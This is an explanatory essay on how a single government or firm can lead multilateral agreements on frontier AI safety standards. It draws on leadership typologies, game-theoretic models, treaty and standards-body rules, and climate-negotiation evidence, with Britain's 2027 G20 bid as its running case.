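# How a single actor can lead multilateral agreements on shared AI safety standards

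## What it means to lead an agreement on AI safety standards

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, told a committee of MPs that governments should agree common safeguards for advanced AI. He promised to seek them through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain cannot order other members to accept them. The American president, Donald Trump, had written in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).

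Political scientists have studied attempts by single actors to lead multilateral agreements since the early 1990s, mostly in environmental diplomacy. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) adopts the classic definition of multilateralism, in which three or more states coordinate their conduct under general principles. Multilateral agreements may be binding or non-binding, and firms sometimes sign them alongside governments. A safety standard is a shared, stated requirement or method for developing, testing, releasing or monitoring AI systems. The most important systems here are frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Agreements on safety standards rarely form unprompted, partly because each party can hope to free-ride, benefiting from the others' restraint without exercising any itself.

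### Leaders, followers and those who are merely ahead

The most widely used definition of leadership comes from the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal, who in 1994 described it as an asymmetrical relationship of influence in which one actor guides others towards a goal over a period of time. Because leadership is a relationship, a government cannot become a leader just by announcing that it is one. In November 2026 the European Parliament passed a resolution that called, among other things, for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation with the EU in a leading role, as The Brussels Times reported in *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. Like Burnham's, this is a bid to lead, and other governments will decide whether either bid succeeds.

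A follower is an actor that changes its position or conduct because of the leader. *Leaders, Pioneers and Followers in Environmental Governance*, by Liefferink, Andersen and colleagues including Diarmuid Torney, uses Torney's definition, under which a follower adopts a policy by reference to another actor's earlier adoption of it. The follower must do this intentionally, but the leader need not intend to be followed. The leader's influence is hard to prove because two governments can easily arrive at the same policy independently. Britain and the United States, for example, announced institutes for testing advanced AI within days of each other in the autumn of 2023, but the dates alone cannot establish that either copied the other.

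Oran Young, who began this line of research, thought a leader must serve the common good, but Underdal disagreed. Underdal's wider definition, which allows for self-interested leaders, suits AI better because a state that promotes a safety standard will often have firms that stand to gain from it. Potential followers will still check that the proposal serves their own interests before they join.

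Scholars also disagree about where leadership ends and domination begins. Underdal counted coercion as a form of leadership. Fang and Zhang (2025), in *Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership*, side with the historian James MacGregor Burns, who did not consider authority that merely compels to be leadership. The two views are closer in practice than in theory, because a threat to close a market can bring a government into negotiations without determining what it will accept. A workable test is whether the weaker party keeps a real choice and some say over the terms. If it has neither, the stronger party is dictating, and compliance will probably last about as long as the pressure does.

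A country can be ahead in AI technology without leading other countries. Fang and Zhang give an example from athletics. Usain Bolt beat his rivals for a decade, but none of them regarded him as their leader, whereas Sebastian Coe, also an Olympic champion, went on to run the sport's world governing body and change its rules. Buying a country's technology does not mean following its lead either, since a ministry can license an American model without accepting an American view of how to test it. A good product also does not attract followers by itself. Equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, performed well for the price, yet many countries followed Washington in banning it. Fang and Zhang apply their framework to the AI rivalry between the United States and China, and conclude that the outcome will depend mainly on which of them can attract and keep followers. That is plausible,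 but their evidence is the two governments' own policy documents from 2016 to 2025, which show what each government was attempting and much less about how third countries responded.

Liefferink and colleagues classify would-be leaders by how ambitious they are at home and how hard they try to move others. An actor that is ambitious at home but doesn't try to recruit others is a pioneer. One that does both is a pusher, and a pusher may be "conditional", acting at home only if others act too. An actor that exhorts others while doing little itself is a symbolic leader, and tends to lack credibility. Britain is hard to classify. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), it will seek international agreement before it introduces an AI law of its own, which places it somewhere between symbolic leader and conditional pusher. But it also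 funds the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, on a budget that the Associated Press puts at about eight times that of its American counterpart.

### Four modes of leadership

*Political leadership and regime formation* (Young, 1991) is one of two sources for the usual typology of leadership. Young asked why some negotiations to create international institutions succeed and others fail, and he distinguished three forms of leadership. Structural leaders turn material resources into bargaining power. Entrepreneurial leaders use negotiating skill to put deals together. Intellectual leaders produce the ideas that everyone else uses to understand the problem. Young also considered charismatic leadership but dropped it because he found no sign that force of personality mattered much in bargaining between states.

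Underdal's 1994 list also had three modes of leadership: coercion, instrumental leadership and unilateral action. The first two correspond roughly to Young's structural and entrepreneurial forms. In the third, which was new, an actor sets an example by dealing with its own share of the problem before others have agreed to deal with theirs. Underdal also noted that unilateral action happens outside the negotiation, instrumental leadership happens inside it, and coercion can happen in either place.

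Later writers put the two lists together, keeping Young's intellectual leadership and Underdal's unilateral action, and arrived at four. The labels still vary from author to author. The names used from here on are these:

- Structural leadership turns market size, technology or money into influence over a negotiation. The EU's AI Act is an example: a developer of general-purpose models that wants to operate in the single market must document its models for regulators, wherever it has its headquarters.
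- Agenda-setting leadership (Young's entrepreneurial, Underdal's instrumental) shapes what the parties negotiate, where, in what order and on whose draft, and brokers the deal. On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, chaired a call on AI that Burnham joined, as the Prime Minister's Office recorded in *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026).
- Intellectual leadership (also ideational or cognitive) shapes how others understand the problem and its solutions. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, attempted it in a November 2026 essay proposing principles for AI legislation, which IBTimes UK summarised in *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.
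- Leadership by unilateral action (also directional or exemplary) means adopting the standard first. Britain began testing frontier models through a state institute in 2023, when no agreement required any government to do so.

In practice, leaders combine these kinds of leadership. The AI Act is a unilateral act as well as a use of market power, since the EU passed it without waiting for anyone else. Young thought that much of the work of building institutions happened through interaction between different kinds of leader, who need not be the same person or government. A country without market power can still have a lot of influence if it writes a good draft that a country with market power takes up.

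### What a safety standard can contain

People in this debate use the word "standard" loosely, so two governments may both favour a standard while having quite different things in mind.

A risk threshold is a stated level of danger at which a developer must act. For example, a threshold might bar a developer from releasing a model without further safeguards if the model is found to give a novice real help towards making a biological weapon. A test method specifies how to determine whether a model has reached the threshold, including which tasks the testers set, how many attempts they allow, and whether they switch off the model's trained refusals. A threshold is of little use without a shared test method, because a developer can stay under it by testing less rigorously.

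Rules on incident reports define what counts as an incident, who must hear of it and how soon. Britain's pending cyber security bill offers a template, as it would set a 24-hour deadline for reporting serious attacks on essential services. Outside access lets independent experts examine a model. Disagreements are usually over details, such as whether the experts see the model before release and whether they get anything beyond the interface that customers use. Shutdown ability means the developer can halt a running model, including any copies, and can show that it has kept this ability.

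Burnham's proposal touches on most of these in general terms: the ability to notice failure and step in, prompt reporting of incidents, and checks by independent experts. Amodei's principles also cover testing and independent evaluation, but they add measures to manage the pace of frontier development, which the British list does not mention. Limiting pace is a much larger request of developers, because it could weaken their position in the market, while reporting rules mean some paperwork and embarrassment.

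The state of the science limits what safety standards can specify. AISI told the prime minister in a letter, quoted in The Straits Times article *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Negotiators can therefore standardise measurement and disclosure with some confidence, but they have far less basis for standardising the safety techniques themselves.

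### The instruments that can carry a standard

The same requirement to test models before release could appear in a treaty, a communiqué or a technical document that only engineers read. The choice of document determines who has a vote and what happens to those who ignore the requirement.

| Instrument | Who may sign or vote | What binds |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States, and some international organisations such as the EU | Legally binding on those that ratify, once enough have done so |
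| Political declaration | Governments, occasionally joined by firms | No legal force; a breach costs reputation |
| Firm pledge | Firms | Usually no legal force, though national law may punish a deceptive promise |
| ISO/IEC standard | National standards bodies, one per country | Voluntary until a law or contract requires it |
| ITU Recommendation | States; member firms help to draft | Voluntary until national law requires it |
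| National or EU law that others copy | One legislature | Binding on whoever operates in that jurisdiction; other countries must pass their own |

Standards written by the technical bodies can become law. ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) are private federations of national standards bodies, and they run a joint committee on AI. The national bodies nominate experts, many of them company employees, to write a draft, and then vote on it. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Each country has one vote, whatever its size, and none has a veto. Projects commonly take between 18 months and three years, which is a long time in frontier AI.

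The ITU (International Telecommunication Union) is a United Nations agency whose members are states, although firms can join its technical work as "sector members". It approves purely technical texts through a fast process in which firms comment alongside governments. Texts with policy or regulatory implications go to a formal consultation of member states. At least 70 per cent of those that reply must agree to take the text forward, and then no member state at the deciding meeting may oppose it. A frontier safety standard would very likely need formal consultation, so a single government could block it.

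Standards from these bodies are voluntary, but World Trade Organization rules push members to base their technical regulations on any relevant international standards. A standard that engineers agree on in committee can therefore become a requirement for selling a product some years later.

Firms can exercise every mode of leadership. A firm can adopt a practice first, publish the research on which a standard rests, convene its competitors, or use its control of a scarce technology as leverage. But it cannot conclude a treaty, which the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines as a written agreement between states. International organisations can also conclude treaties under international law, but companies cannot. In 1952, the International Court of Justice held that an oil concession between Iran and the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was a contract, not a treaty, even though the British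 government had helped to bring it about. Microsoft has signed a framework agreement on AI and human rights with the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states (Council of Europe, 2026), but it cannot sign that organisation's AI treaty, which is open only to states and the EU.

Natorski finds the same hierarchy in less formal settings. Firms and campaigners now attend most AI forums, but states still have the final say over the agenda, the negotiations and how agreements are carried out. He relies on public documents and his own attendance at United Nations and military-AI meetings up to mid-2025, so he may have missed informal influence. Legally, however, a firm that wants its standard in a treaty certainly needs at least one government to put it forward.

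### What covers frontier AI today

The strongest binding rules on frontier models come from a single jurisdiction, the EU. Its AI Act puts special oversight on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that covers large-scale chemical, biological and nuclear threats, cyber offences and loss of human control, as Business Today explained in *EU's AI Act goes live*. An AI Office in the European Commission supervises the developers, which can be fined a percentage of their worldwide turnover. The Act binds any firm that sells into the EU but puts no obligation on other governments.

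Non-binding texts have wider membership than binding ones. In the declaration of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but set no threshold or test. At the follow-up summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 firms pledged to publish the risk levels they would consider intolerable and to hold back models that they could not keep below those levels. The OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI and the United Nations' 2024 Global Digital Compact are broader and vaguer, and neither is specifically about frontier systems. The best-known ISO/IEC standard on AI, 42001, describes how an organisation should manage its AI risks but does not specify what a model must not be able to do.

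The one treaty falls between these. It is a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Parties must adopt measures to identify, assess and reduce AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These include, where appropriate, testing systems before first use and after significant changes. Each party must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, and report on its efforts to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining. The treaty creates no court and sets no penalties. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

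The convention has large gaps as a tool for frontier safety. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. For private companies, a party may either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures" of its own choosing. Norway and the EU chose the first course and Ukraine the second, according to the Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The convention also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The danger Burnham described, of AI systems that build their successors without human direction, would arise mainly inside laboratories before release. The convention requires parties to do little more about that stage than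 exchange information on the risks they find.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is not in force. Five signatories must ratify it first, including at least three Council of Europe member states. By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed, but the register listed only the EU's ratification, recorded on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). China took no part in the drafting and cannot sign. It could join only by invitation after the convention enters into force, with the unanimous consent of the existing parties.

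Signing alone has some legal effect, since a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), published by the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports lawyer Mujib Jimoh's view that the convention is for now "expressive hard law", meaning a binding form that works mainly as a signal. Governments get credit for signing while ratification waits on parliaments and ministries. Some may also be wary of the conference of the parties, which would over time develop shared expectations that limit their freedom to set policy at home, perhaps while competitors accept no such constraints.

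The convention needs only four more ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, and would come into force about three months after receiving them. Fifteen of the signatories are members, including Britain, which signed on the first day.

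## Deciding what kind of leadership the problem needs

An actor that wants to lead needs to find out why agreement is missing before choosing how to pursue it. Reminders may be enough for a government that has simply not found the parliamentary time to ratify the Council of Europe's convention, but they won't work on one that wants different terms or hopes its competitors will accept the rules while it stays out.

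One way to make the diagnosis is to use game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Three simple games between two countries, A and B, cover most of the possibilities. The numbers below are invented and show how much each country values each outcome, with A's value first.

### Three reasons why two countries fail to agree

Suppose countries A and B want to exchange reports of AI incidents and must each choose a scale for grading them, either numbers or letters. If they choose the same scale, each gets 3. If they choose different scales, each gets 0. Game theorists call this pure coordination, and the only risk is that the two choose differently. If both choose at random, they will match half the time and get 1.5 each on average. An announcement solves the problem. Once A says that it will use numbers, B does best by using numbers too, and A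 then has no reason to go back on its word. Nobody has to enforce the choice, so the leader only has to be heard before someone else announces letters.

Coordination is harder when countries prefer different standards. Suppose countries A and B each have their own method for testing models. If both use A's method, A gets a value of 4 and B gets 2. If both use B's, the values are reversed, and if they use different methods, both get 0. Each country would rather use the other's method than have no common method, but an announcement no longer settles the choice because both countries can make one. A country can settle it by committing to its own method first. If A has already written its method into law and trained its inspectors, B must choose between 2 and 0, and will choose 2. Market power has a similar effect, since a country that can tolerate a long mismatch can wait for the other to give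 in.

Holding out hurts both countries. If neither can commit, and each gambles on the other giving way, then in equilibrium each insists on its own method two-thirds of the time. They end up with the same method in only four cases out of nine and average about 1.3 each, less than the 2 a country gets by adopting the other's method. A trade across two issues works much better. If the countries adopt A's test method and B's reporting rules, and value the two issues equally, each gets 6 in total.

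In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner found this pattern in disputes over radio frequencies and international telecommunications. Every state would have been worse off without common rules, but many sets of rules would have worked. These sets lay on the Pareto frontier, where no state can gain unless another loses, and the states' relative bargaining power mainly determined which one they adopted. Disputes broke out when new technology changed the balance of power, which suggests that a testing standard built around today's leading AI developers may not survive a change in who leads.

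Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe qualified this view in a 2003 study of product standards at ISO and IEC, arguing that American economic power did not guarantee success in those bodies. European countries often did better because each had a well-organised national system that could gather its firms' views and present them early, while the United States had many competing standards organisations. Firms whose preferred standard lost then had to pay to switch to the one adopted. In a committee where each country has one vote, good preparation can make up for a small market.

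In the prisoners' dilemma, countries A and B could agree on terms for holding back a dangerous kind of model and still not keep them.

| | B complies | B breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A breaches** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B complies, A gets 3 by complying and 4 by breaching. If B breaches, A gets 0 by complying and 1 by breaching. A gets one more by breaching in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both breach and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by complying. A promise to comply is weak evidence here because a country that intends to breach would make the same promise. Complying first is also risky, although rivals sometimes respond to one side's extra effort better than this game predicts.

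A penalty for breaching helps. If the penalty is *c*, the value of breaching falls to 4 − *c* when the other country complies and 1 − *c* when it does not. Complying is better in both cases if *c* is greater than 1. The penalty could be a fine, a lost market or a damaged reputation, but it only applies if someone notices the breach. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the penalty has to exceed 2. If they catch one in ten, it has to exceed 10. An agreement with poor verification (checking by someone other than the country that made the promise) therefore needs much harsher penalties.

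Repeated dealings can also supply the penalty. If the countries play the game again and again, and each stops complying for good after the other's first breach, a country that breaches gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round. Each country then does better by complying if it values the next round more than a third as much as the present one. That condition is easy to meet in trade policy but may be hard to meet in AI, where a government that expects a short lead to be decisive might think its rival will never get the chance to retaliate.

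### How many states it takes

With more than two states, each can hope that the others will do the work. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger thought that a single dominant state could solve this problem. In his 1973 book on the Great Depression, he argued that the slump was so deep and long because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was not yet willing to. Other scholars developed this idea into hegemonic stability theory. According to the theory, an open and stable world economy is a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contribute, and states will not supply enough of it unless one of them, the hegemon, is large enough to gain from supplying it alone. The theory rests mainly on two cases, Britain in the late nineteenth century and the United States in the mid-twentieth. If it applied to AI safety, middle powers such as Britain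 could do little except lobby the United States.

Duncan Snidal objected in 1985 that the theory assumes states cannot act collectively. If a few of them can, they can replace the hegemon, and its decline may even leave the other states better off because it can no longer dictate the terms. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed with his conclusion but found his argument unsound, and built a different model to support it. Robert Keohane, in *After Hegemony* (1984), accepted that cooperation is very difficult to organise, but thought that international institutions could keep it going without a hegemon by helping states monitor one another.

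A group of states can take the place of a hegemon if its members gain by complying together. Suppose a state gives up 10 units of benefit to comply with a safety standard, and each state that complies gives every member of the group, including itself, 3 units. A state that complies alone has a net loss of 7. If two comply, each has a net loss of 4, and if three comply, each has a net loss of 1. If four comply, each receives 12 and gives up 10, for a net gain of 2, so four is the smallest group that can sustain itself.

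Each of the four members stays because if one left, the other three would be worse off complying and would stop, so the deserter's gain would fall from 2 to zero. A fifth member makes this less secure if the benefits also reach outsiders. Five compliers gain 5 each, but any one of them could leave, expect the other four to carry on, and gain 12 without complying. If the group can keep the benefits to itself, however, a member that leaves gives up 5 and gets nothing, and outsiders have a reason to join, perhaps up to a tipping point after which most of the rest follow. A club of states could restrict shared test results and incident warnings to its members in this way, but outsiders would still benefit from a lower risk of global catastrophe.

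A state would act alone if its own compliance were worth more to it than the cost. In this example, its benefit would have to rise from 3 to more than 10, or its cost fall from 10 to less than 3. The cost might be that low for a country whose developers already run the tests that a standard requires. The benefit might be that high for a country that hosts most of the world's frontier developers, because regulating them would remove much of the danger to its own population. The United States comes closest to this description. Four states with no frontier developers would provide much less than 3 each, so the choice of states matters a good deal.

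### Which game each AI safety standard resembles

Nobody knows the real payoffs for AI safety standards, and governments may disagree about them, so sorting the standards by game takes some judgement.

Test methods mostly pose a coordination problem, since regulators and developers all gain if a result from one country means the same thing in another. Agreeing on file formats and vocabulary is almost purely a matter of coordination. The choice of tasks, the number of attempts and the treatment of a model's refusals are more contentious, because institutes and firms have invested in their own methods and will prefer ones that suit their own models. A leader with a good early draft and one large user has a strong advantage in setting test methods. But if failing a test would keep a model off the market, developers will fight over the method as hard as over the rule itself.

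Incident reporting is partly a coordination problem, because countries must agree on the form, the deadline and the definition of an incident. Filing honest reports is closer to a prisoners' dilemma, because each country learns from the others' reports while its own may expose its firms to embarrassment and lawsuits. The temptation to withhold information is fairly small, though, and a leader can reduce it without threatening anyone. For example, keeping reports confidential lowers these risks and may be enough to make honest reporting worthwhile.

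Agreeing on release thresholds looks like a prisoners' dilemma when holding a model back means losing customers to a competitor. It looks easier when the model endangers the country that releases it, because a government that believes a model could help someone make a biological weapon has good reason to stop its release whatever other countries do. Thresholds for the most serious and best-documented dangers should therefore be easier to agree on than thresholds for disputed ones. A model's public release is also easy to observe, even if the test results behind the decision are not.

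Limits on the pace of development are the hardest to enforce. A country could gain a great deal commercially and militarily by breaching them, and the work happens inside laboratories and data centres, where outsiders may not see it. Deterring a breach would take a high penalty and a good chance of detection, and few countries could bring about either.

But the difficulty depends partly on what governments believe. If both came to think that racing ahead is dangerous even for the winner, breaching while the other complies might be worth 2 instead of 4. Complying would then be the best response to a country that complies, since 3 is more than 2, though breaching would still be the best response to a country that breaches. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side needs confidence that the other will comply more than it needs a penalty. Intellectual leadership could change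 these beliefs where threats would fail, provided the evidence of danger convinced officials in both Washington and Beijing.

Burnham's proposals leave out pace, so they address problems that a country of Britain's size has some chance of solving, whether or not he intended it. The firms that promised in Seoul to hold back dangerous models relied on an announcement to deal with something close to a prisoners' dilemma, so their promise is likely to be weakest when a competitor is about to release a similar model. A government can make the opposite mistake by demanding inspectors and sanctions for a shared reporting form, which will frighten off countries that would have adopted the form voluntarily.

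### What the leader can bring

Once the would-be leader knows which kind of problem it faces, it can check whether it has the right assets. In a prisoners' dilemma, it needs structural assets, such as a market that others want to enter, technology that they need or money to compensate them. When governments prefer different standards, it also needs diplomats who can spot a possible trade and whom both sides trust. Expertise is most valuable when governments are unsure how dangerous a system is or how to test it.

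Small countries have led with expertise and skill alone. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of two decades of research, cites studies of the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland, which relied on scientific knowledge and their delegations' tactical ability. It contrasts them with the United States, whose unilateral approach often hindered common goals.

The leader's politics at home also belong in the audit, because others will ask whether it can keep its own promises. In a 2018 study of American climate leadership, Charles Parker and Christer Karlsson, political scientists at Uppsala University, show that American negotiators worked to keep the 2015 Paris Agreement from needing the Senate's approval, in particular by insisting that national emissions targets not be legally binding. This allowed President Obama to join, but in June 2017 his successor announced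 that the United States would withdraw. A leader that cannot bind itself can still get an agreement, but the agreement may have to be weaker as a result.

By this reasoning, Britain is well placed to lead on test methods and incident reports because it has AISI's expertise and will chair the G20. But it has no AI law of its own, and its market is too small to make a breach very costly for an American or Chinese developer. It would need a partner with more market power, such as the EU, to lead on release thresholds. To lead on limits to the pace of AI development, it would need the United States and China, which it is still trying to persuade.

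### Whether others accept the leader

Resources do not make other governments willing to follow. Robyn Eckersley's *Rethinking leadership* defines leadership as influence that followers regard as legitimate. Followers must share the leader's purpose, accept the means, and be able to withhold their consent. Reluctant acquiescence counts as consent, but coercion does not, and Eckersley regards a leader's resort to coercion as a sign that leadership has failed. Leaders and followers may also understand a payment differently. Richer countries may think of climate finance as an inducement, while poorer ones regard it as a responsibility that the rich have accepted. A government that offers to fund AI testing in poorer countries should expect the same difference of view.

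The best evidence on what followers think comes from the UN climate talks, where Linköping University has run its *International negotiations survey* since the 2007 Bali conference. Parker and Karlsson used 3,661 of its questionnaires, which researchers handed out in person at the eight annual summits from 2008 to 2015. About 65 per cent of the people approached responded. Some 42 per cent of respondents were government delegates, and the rest were observers such as campaigners, researchers and journalists. In answer to an open question, respondents could name any number of countries, groups or organisations, or none, as having "a leading role in climate negotiations".

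The table gives the percentage of delegates who named each of the three front-runners.

| Summit | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poznań, 2008 | 58 | 19 | 50 |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | 42 | 47 | 50 |
| Cancún, 2010 | 50 | 48 | 51 |
| Durban, 2011 | 51 | 37 | 46 |
| Doha, 2012 | 54 | 31 | 49 |
| Warsaw, 2013 | 49 | 38 | 46 |
| Lima, 2014 | 51 | 46 | 44 |
| Paris, 2015 | 36 | 48 | 46 |

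No actor was ever the only recognized leader. In 2008 the United States was the most powerful country in the world, yet fewer than one in five delegates named it as a leader, because the Bush administration had taken little part in the talks. A year later, Obama was in office, American diplomats were active again, and the share had more than doubled. It fell after Congress failed to pass a climate law and recovered once Obama began to use executive powers. Parker and Karlsson conclude that power alone does not earn recognition, and that others also look for active diplomacy and action at home. The 2009 jump is too large to be chance. Smaller changes are less reliable because the sample averages only about 190 delegates per summit and the researchers could not select them at random. As a rough guide, a change of less than ten percentage points from one summit to the next may not reflect a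 real shift in opinion.

Leaders were also recognised more often in their own regions. Among all respondents at the Paris summit, including observers, 81 per cent of North Americans named the United States as a leader, compared with 35 per cent of Africans. For the EU, the figures were 61 per cent of Europeans and 17 per cent of Africans. A European government that tests its AI proposals only on its neighbours would overestimate their support elsewhere.

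Two further studies from the same programme examined what followers look for. *The Legitimacy of Leadership in International Climate Change Negotiations* (Karlsson, Hjerpe and colleagues, 2012) drew on the summits of 2008 to 2010 and found that a would-be leader had to appear devoted to the common good. *Climate change leaders and followers* (Parker, Karlsson and Hjerpe, 2015) added the 2011 summit and compared this quality with the four modes of leadership. Eckersley reports that commitment to the common good mattered most and that, of the four modes, the ability to provide resources and inducements mattered least. Delegates may not like to admit that money sways them, so the low ranking of resources is less convincing than the high ranking of the common good. Resources could also matter more in AI, where a few countries control the chips and the leading models.

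The survey measures whom respondents recognized as leaders, not how much influence those leaders had. Respondents may have named whoever was most powerful or most visible. Parker and Karlsson reply that the answers changed faster than power does. That is a fair point about power, but visibility could still explain the answers. Half of the delegates at Copenhagen said that China had a leading role, although one scholar whom Eckersley quotes calls it a "wrecker" of that summit. Some of those delegates may have been thinking of its ability to block a deal.

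The EU's figures suggest that an actor can also have influence without much recognition. Its share fell to its lowest point in Paris, where it had built the High-Ambition Coalition of about 80 countries, which the United States joined late in the talks. The coalition helped secure reviews of national targets every five years, although India and others wanted them every ten years.

To show influence, a researcher has to find a party that changed its position because of the leader. Parker and Karlsson partly do this by comparing American goals with the final texts. They trace the rule that each country sets its own target, for example, to American submissions of 2013. But several other countries wanted similar things, so a match between goal and text may reflect shared preferences more than persuasion. Eckersley followed the negotiations on national targets from 2013 to 2015 and concluded that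 the United States led throughout, mostly by striking bargains, while China mainly defended its own position until the final year, although the delegates in Paris had rated the two countries almost equally.

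## Acting first: safety rules adopted before others agree

A government or firm can adopt a safety rule before anyone else agrees to it. This requires no negotiation, so even actors with little else to offer can try to lead this way. But they lead only if others then do something they would not have done anyway. Much of the best work on when this happens comes from environmental economists, who have studied why a country would cut its pollution before its neighbours do.

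### How a first move can draw others in

Acting first can show that a rule costs less than others feared. In *Global impact of national climate policy in the Nordic countries*, Greaker, Golombek and Hoel (2018) looked for ways small countries could influence larger ones, since Nordic emissions are too small to make much difference by themselves. In one of their models, two countries must each decide whether to become a low-emission society without knowing the cost.

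Suppose, in an example with invented numbers, that two countries, A and B, are each deciding whether to act. A country that acts gives both countries 4 units of benefit and gets 1 more for itself, from cleaner air for example. Acting costs either 4 or 12 units, and the cost is the same for both. A puts the chance of the low cost at 60 per cent, so its expected cost is 7.2. B puts it at 50 per cent, so its expected cost is 8. Acting alone brings a country only 5 units, so neither acts. But A can also take B's reaction into account. If A acts and the cost turns out to be 4, B will see this and act too, because its benefit of 5 exceeds the cost. That 60 per cent chance of another 4 units raises A's expected benefit by 2.4 to 7.4, just above its expected cost of 7.2.

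This works only if the low cost is very low. If it were 6, B would see A succeed and still do nothing. Greaker and colleagues suspected that climate technology was not yet cheap enough in 2018, and added that other countries might think the Nordics too unusual to learn from. AI developers could say the same of a rival with richer investors or fewer consumer products.

Sometimes the leader already knows the cost and has to convince others. *Unilateral actions* (Brandt, 2003) models a country that can pay to find out what cutting its emissions would cost, when other countries' costs are similar. Announcing that the cost is low wouldn't convince the others, because every country wants the others to believe this and do more, whether or not it is true. The country can instead make a cut so large that a country with high costs would not find it worthwhile, even if the cut fooled everybody. The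 others then conclude that their own costs are low and increase their efforts. If countries' costs are unrelated, the incentive reverses, and the country would rather appear to have high costs so that others do more to compensate.

Brandt also explains why leaders of this kind are so often disappointed. The country that moves first is likely to be the one that most expects others to respond, and the highest of several estimates is probably too high. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who has overvalued the prize. A would-be leader should therefore discount its forecast of who will follow, or have another reason to act, such as the export market that Denmark could expect for its windmills.

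A leader can also make it cheaper for others to follow the rule. Golombek and Hoel, in *Unilateral Emission Reductions and Cross-Country Technology Spillovers*, identify cases in which one group of countries cuts its emissions and develops better technology as a result, which leads other countries to cut theirs. Greaker and colleagues consider this the most promising route for a small country. They cite work by Beisland in which cheaper technology leads countries to do more and makes more of them willing to join a treaty and stay in it.

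But the technology has to spread to others. Norway's state energy fund gave an aluminium company 1.6 billion kroner to develop a cleaner smelting line. According to press reports cited by Greaker and colleagues, the company decided to keep the innovation secret in case competitors copied it. An AI developer that adopts strict tests but keeps its methods secret teaches others just as little. By contrast, AISI released Inspect, its software for testing models, in 2024 for anyone to use free of charge. Burnham has now also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

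Domestic rules can also lead companies that fought them to campaign for a treaty, because firms bound by a rule at home usually want their foreign competitors to face it too. Brandt describes a second effect, in countries that might follow. Industry groups there resist regulation by claiming it will be ruinously expensive, and they lose some influence once a similar country has complied at modest cost.

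Finally, making a sacrifice first may earn trust or a favour in return. In one experiment that Greaker and colleagues cite, a player could send money to a second player, and the experimenters multiplied the amount sent. Of the second players, 85 per cent sent back more than the first had given up. Greaker and colleagues doubt that climate policy works this way, because developing countries think rich ones are merely doing what they should already have done. Governments of countries without frontier developers may view a safety law in a country that profits from AI in much the same way.

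### When others relax instead

The standard objection to acting first, from Hoel's *Global environmental problems* (1991), is that when countries contribute to the same goal, one country's extra effort reduces the need for effort from the others.

In a model with two countries, each receives a benefit of 12*T* − *T*²/2 from their total effort, *T*, so each further unit of effort adds a little less than the one before. Contributing effort *e* subtracts *e*²/2 from a country's own benefit. Each country does best by increasing its effort until the next unit would subtract as much as it adds, which happens when its effort is (12 − the other's effort)/2. If both do this, both choose 4, because (12 − 4)/2 is 4.

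If one country instead commits to 6 units of effort, the other's best response falls from 4 to (12 − 6)/2 = 3. The leader has added 2 units, but the total rises by only 1, from 8 to 9. If the leader's work also halves the follower's costs, the follower's best response is (12 − 6)/1.5 = 4, so it doesn't reduce its effort and the total reaches 10.

| | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Total | Leader's net benefit | Follower's net benefit |
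|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody leads | 4 | 4 | 8 | 56 | 56 |
| Leader commits to 6 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 49.5 | 63 |
| Leader commits to 6 and halves the follower's costs | 6 | 4 | 10 | 52 | 66 |
| Leader halves the follower's costs and makes no commitment | 3 | 6 | 9 | 63 | 58.5 |

The last two columns show why self-interested governments rarely lead by effort alone. Committing to 6 makes the leader worse off and the follower better off. The leader does much better by cutting the follower's costs and then reducing its own effort to 3, at least if developing the technology costs less than the 7 units it gains. Greaker and colleagues report the same result from two 1990s papers, in which rich countries should spend more than they otherwise would on technology that poor countries need, and less on technology for themselves. But a leader that wants the largest total has to share its technology and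 keep its commitment.

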